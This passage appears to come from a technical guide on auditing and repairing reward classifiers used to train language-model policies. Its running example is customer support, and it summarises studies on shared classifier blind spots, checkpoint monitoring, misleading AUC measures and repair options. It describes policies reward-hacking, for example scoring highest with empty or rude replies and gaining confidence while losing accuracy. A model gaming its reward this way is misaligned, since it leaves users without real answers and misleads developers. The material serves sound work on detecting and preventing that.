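| Put the same facts in a list | stay the same | stay the same |
| Repeat the same facts at greater length | stay the same | stay the same |
| Add a contemptuous remark | stay the same | fall |

Politeness is partly a matter of style, so a change of style is sometimes relevant, and the company has to decide for each classifier which edits should change its score. It should also check whether the classifiers respond to the same irrelevant edits. If putting the facts in a list raises both scores, the policy is rewarded twice for the same irrelevant feature, and the classifiers' agreement will make the list look like an improvement.

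Developers can test only the features they think of. *UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for others by looking for features that predict the label in a set of texts. In the labeled replies of RewardBench 2, it found length and formatting biases without being told to look for them. Markdown headings helped predict the label for factuality questions, and a teacherly opening helped for mathematics questions. The analysis covered labeled replies, not a particular reward model, so it shows which shortcuts a classifier could learn from such data. The company would still have to edit replies to find out whether its own classifiers use those shortcuts.

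### Finding errors that two classifiers share

Testing two classifiers on pairs of contradictory statements reveals some shared errors, but not those where both accept the false statement and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also took the statements that two of their activation-based classifiers accepted and tried to rank them by how likely they were to be false.

Each ranking was scored by its AUC, the probability that it rates a false statement as more suspicious than a true one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on labeled examples reached 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on new datasets. It did worse than chance on some combinations of models and data, so a detector trained on another task could send reviewers to the wrong replies.

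A simpler method ranked statements by how close their scores were to the acceptance cutoff. It needed no labels beyond those used to train the classifiers, and its AUC was 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of classifier. In one test, 23% of the statements in the tenth closest to the cutoff were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted statements, so reviewers who checked that tenth first would find errors more than twice as fast as with random checks.

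This shortcut may work less well for a reward, because optimization favors replies that score far above the cutoff. Bad replies that score 0.97 because of a shared blind spot would be near the bottom of the review list. The company should use the ranking for ordinary drafts and review the highest-scoring replies separately.

Using both models' activations together worked no better than using the better model's alone. A more accurate truth classifier detected shared errors with an AUC of 0.90, outperforming the specialized detector. The company would therefore probably do better to invest in a better detector of unsupported claims than in a tool that analyzes how its existing detectors agree.

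### What to watch during training

The audit before training can't include replies that the policy has not yet learned to write. The company should therefore save a checkpoint at regular intervals during training and audit each checkpoint's replies to the same set of prompts.

| Evidence | Warning sign | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| A held-out classifier with a different lineage | Its score levels off or falls while the reward rises | The held-out classifier handles the new style badly |
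| Length, lists, numbers and stock phrases | A steady change with no benefit to customers | The starting policy's answers were too short |
| Human ratings of the highest-scoring replies | Replies with the same score get lower ratings than before | Different reviewers or instructions |

The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop. In all four main runs of the checklist experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, it was highest at or near the last checkpoint. But with the weak scorer, the reward given by their panel of three outside models peaked in the middle of training.

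The panel was expensive because it judged every criterion at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that uses only the policy. They showed the policy the checklist and had it write ten replies to each of 300 prompts. They then compared how likely the policy was to write those replies with and without the checklist. A small difference means the policy already writes as if it could see the checklist.

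In each run, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The company could try using its labeling instructions in place of the checklist, though ready-made classifiers may not follow them closely. The measure also wouldn't detect a missing property that the instructions don't mention, such as usefulness.

Simple statistics take so little compute that they can be calculated for every reply. Simple counts would have revealed the changes that Eisenstein and colleagues found, such as more lists and fewer numbers. In the customer-support example, a fall in the share of replies that mention a date or a number of days would be an early sign of empty replies.

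Human reviewers should see the highest-scoring replies, to find out what the reward favors most, and a random sample, to estimate how common the problem has become. They should not see the scores, because a high score may influence their ratings.

The company should choose its stopping rule before training starts. Suppose reviewers rate replies to the same 100 prompts at every checkpoint, and the change in rating for a single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.3. The average change then has a standard error of 0.03, so a fall of less than about 0.06 could easily be chance. A reasonable rule is to stop when the average rating is more than 0.06 below its best value at two checkpoints in a row, then return to the best checkpoint. If reviewers repeatedly find the same serious fault among the highest-scoring replies, the company should pause training immediately.

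The held-out classifier has to stay out of the reward. Once the policy trains on that classifier's score, it can exploit the classifier's errors too, and the company needs another classifier for monitoring. Choosing the best of many checkpoints by the held-out classifier's score also exploits its errors slightly, so the final check should use fresh human ratings.

### Why a sound component can seem to fail

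*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a component's accuracy can fall during training because the policy has improved. This happens when the developer measures the component against overall success instead of against the property it is meant to detect. A developer who doesn't realize this may respond to the drop by retraining the component.

Suppose a reply succeeds only if it is both polite and correct, and the developer measures how often the politeness classifier scores a successful reply above an unsuccessful one. Some unsuccessful replies are impolite. The others are polite but incorrect, and q is their share of all unsuccessful replies. The classifier's AUC is then

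AUC = (1 − q) · A_own + q · A_other

A_own is the AUC for separating successful replies from impolite ones, which is the task the classifier was built for. A_other is the AUC for separating successful replies from polite but incorrect ones. A perfect politeness check gives all polite replies the same score, so its A_other is 0.5. Its overall AUC is 1 − q/2, where q is the share of unsuccessful replies that are polite but incorrect. As the policy learns to be polite, q approaches 1 and the AUC of even a perfect check falls toward 0.5.

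Cieślak and Łubiński observed this on the GSM8K mathematics problems. A solution succeeded if it was correct and put the final answer in a box. One classifier scored the format and another scored correctness. The researchers trained the policy with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. They chose the pairs by the sum of the two scores.

| | Before training | After training |
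|---|---|---|
| Solutions in the required format | 42% | 98% |
| Solutions that were also correct | 30% | 65% |
| q | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Format classifier's AUC against overall success | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| A_own | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| A_other | 0.507 | 0.489 |

The format classifier could still recognize a badly formatted solution almost perfectly. It seemed to have become useless because the policy now wrote so few of them that they hardly affected the overall AUC.

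The overall AUC sometimes provides no information about A_own. Before training, the AUC was 0.92 and q was 0.16, so A_own had to be at least 0.90. After training, the AUC was 0.51 and q was 0.96, so A_own could have been anything from 0 to 1. This happens whenever q is at least as large as both the AUC and 1 minus the AUC.

A low AUC doesn't prove that the classifier is sound, either. In another test, Cieślak and Łubiński used a classifier that judged whether engine designs were feasible. An unconstrained generator found designs that the classifier gave a 0.9999 probability of being feasible, but only 1.8% of them were. This classifier had failed, and its overall AUC was also low.

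The overall AUC can even favor a worse classifier. In the engine test, a learned feasibility classifier had an A_own of 0.966 and an A_other of 0.519, compared with 1 and 0.5 for an exact check. When q exceeds 0.64, the learned classifier's advantage on other failures outweighs its disadvantage on its own failures. At the observed q of 0.97, its overall AUC was 0.532 and the exact check's was 0.515, so a developer who chose by overall AUC would replace the exact check with the learned classifier.

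### How retraining can damage a good classifier

Cieślak and Łubiński then tested what happens when a developer acts on the misleading measure. Language models proposed programs for processing heart signals that had to fit limits on time and memory. The original classifiers recognized programs within these limits perfectly. They retrained these classifiers on the outputs of improved policies, using three kinds of data, and tested them on the policies' outputs from before the improvement. The table shows the AUC for the limits alone, for two policies and two types of classifier.

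| Data for retraining | Llama, neural network | Llama, decision trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Current outputs, labeled for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| Current outputs, labeled for the limits | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus an equal number of earlier outputs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

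Classifiers trained on labels for overall success learned to combine the limits with other requirements. Correct labels mostly avoided this, but one classifier still fell to 0.765 because the improved policy rarely broke the limits, which left too few failures to learn from. Adding earlier outputs restored the missing failures and prevented the drop.

The damage also affected best-of-16 selection. When classifiers that had been retrained on overall success screened the programs, more of the selected programs broke the limits, and the share of prompts with a successful program fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. A rule that automatically retrained any classifier whose overall AUC fell by 0.05 would have retrained all four, although all four were perfect.

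The company can guard against blind spots by keeping a set of known failures for each component. The politeness set would include crude insults, curt replies and contempt in formal language, along with acceptable replies for comparison. The company should test every version of the classifier on this set and include similar examples whenever it retrains. It should also add new kinds of failure as reviewers discover them, because testing on old failures is unlikely to reveal a blind spot that the policy exploits later.

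Collecting failures early saves labeling. When q is 0.96, one in 25 unsuccessful replies is a failure of the component in question, so finding 100 of them means sorting about 2,500 unsuccessful replies. In a test on short texts labeled for emotions, retraining a classifier on its own failures helped more than retraining it on random examples. With only eight of its own failures, the retrained classifier had an AUC of 0.545. Adding 80 random examples raised it to 0.550, while adding 80 more of its own failures raised it to 0.606.

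The evidence on retraining comes from small classifiers, and questions about time and memory limits have exact answers. Cieślak and Łubiński did not retrain a large language model or use a retrained classifier in further reinforcement learning. A company that labels each property separately avoids the misleading AUC, but it can still run out of failures as the policy improves, so it also needs the stored set.

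### Choosing a repair

When reviewers find a shared blind spot, the company has five main options, and it can combine them.

| Response | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a classifier | A hosted service, or a classifier trained on the wrong kind of text | The replacement has unknown blind spots |
| Add a check that works differently | Facts, dates and other things a program can verify | Many properties have no such check |
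| Retrain on labeled failures | A specific fault in a classifier the company can modify | It needs new labels and may create another bias |
| Lower the optimization pressure | Immediate protection, or a fault nobody understands yet | It also limits real improvement |
| Drop the component | A score that does more harm than good | Its property may become unmeasured |

The quickest response is to reduce the optimization pressure by stopping earlier, sampling fewer replies or strengthening the KL penalty. This makes sense while the company investigates, and it also limits the damage from blind spots that nobody has found. However, the reward still ranks the same bad replies too high, so the problem returns if the company increases the pressure again.

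When a program can detect a fault, the strongest repair is usually a programmed check, which doesn't depend on the classifiers' training data. The company could extract the number of days from each reply and compare it with the help page. Experiments by Rentschler and Roberts suggest that such a check can help even when it covers only some prompts, since having correct answers for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable.

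Retraining is more attractive when the fault is a matter of judgment, such as whether a reply is contemptuous. *RewardExplainer* (2026) gives some evidence that targeted examples work. It identified six biases by editing replies, then fine-tuned three reward models on examples designed to counter them. All three improved on two bias benchmarks and largely kept their general accuracy. As a control, it also fine-tuned models on an equal amount of general preference data, to check whether additional training alone explained the gain. Editing a model's internal features directly avoids retraining, but according to *BiasReducer* (2026), existing editing methods apply a fixed correction to a bias that the developer has specified in advance.

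A repair that improves benchmark results may still fail during training. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a public reward model, adding a penalty for long replies. The replies became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the policy answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

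They also prove that tests on a fixed set of replies can't distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere or makes the policy worse. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every reply in the set, because the newly trained policy may write replies that the set doesn't represent. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. They propose training or selecting with the repaired reward, then measuring the new outputs for correctness and for several other features, such as length, confidence and flattery.

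A replacement classifier needs the same test, because it may reward something else. Dropping a classifier without replacing it is rarely enough. If the company removed the politeness score from the kettle example, the useful and rude replies would tie at 1.91, and the empty reply would still score highest, at 1.98.

Retraining is a practical fix for the rude reply because the company can download and modify the politeness classifier. The company could collect pairs of replies that differ only in a contemptuous remark, add the stored examples of other rude replies, and keep some pairs for testing. If the retrained classifier still misses new forms of contempt, a classifier trained on customer-service emails would be a better choice.

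Retraining can't fix the empty reply, so the reward needs a new component that checks whether the customer got an answer. For questions about returns, a program could require the reply to include a number of days or a date. A policy could pass that check with the wrong date, so the same trial run would have to include the comparison with the help page.
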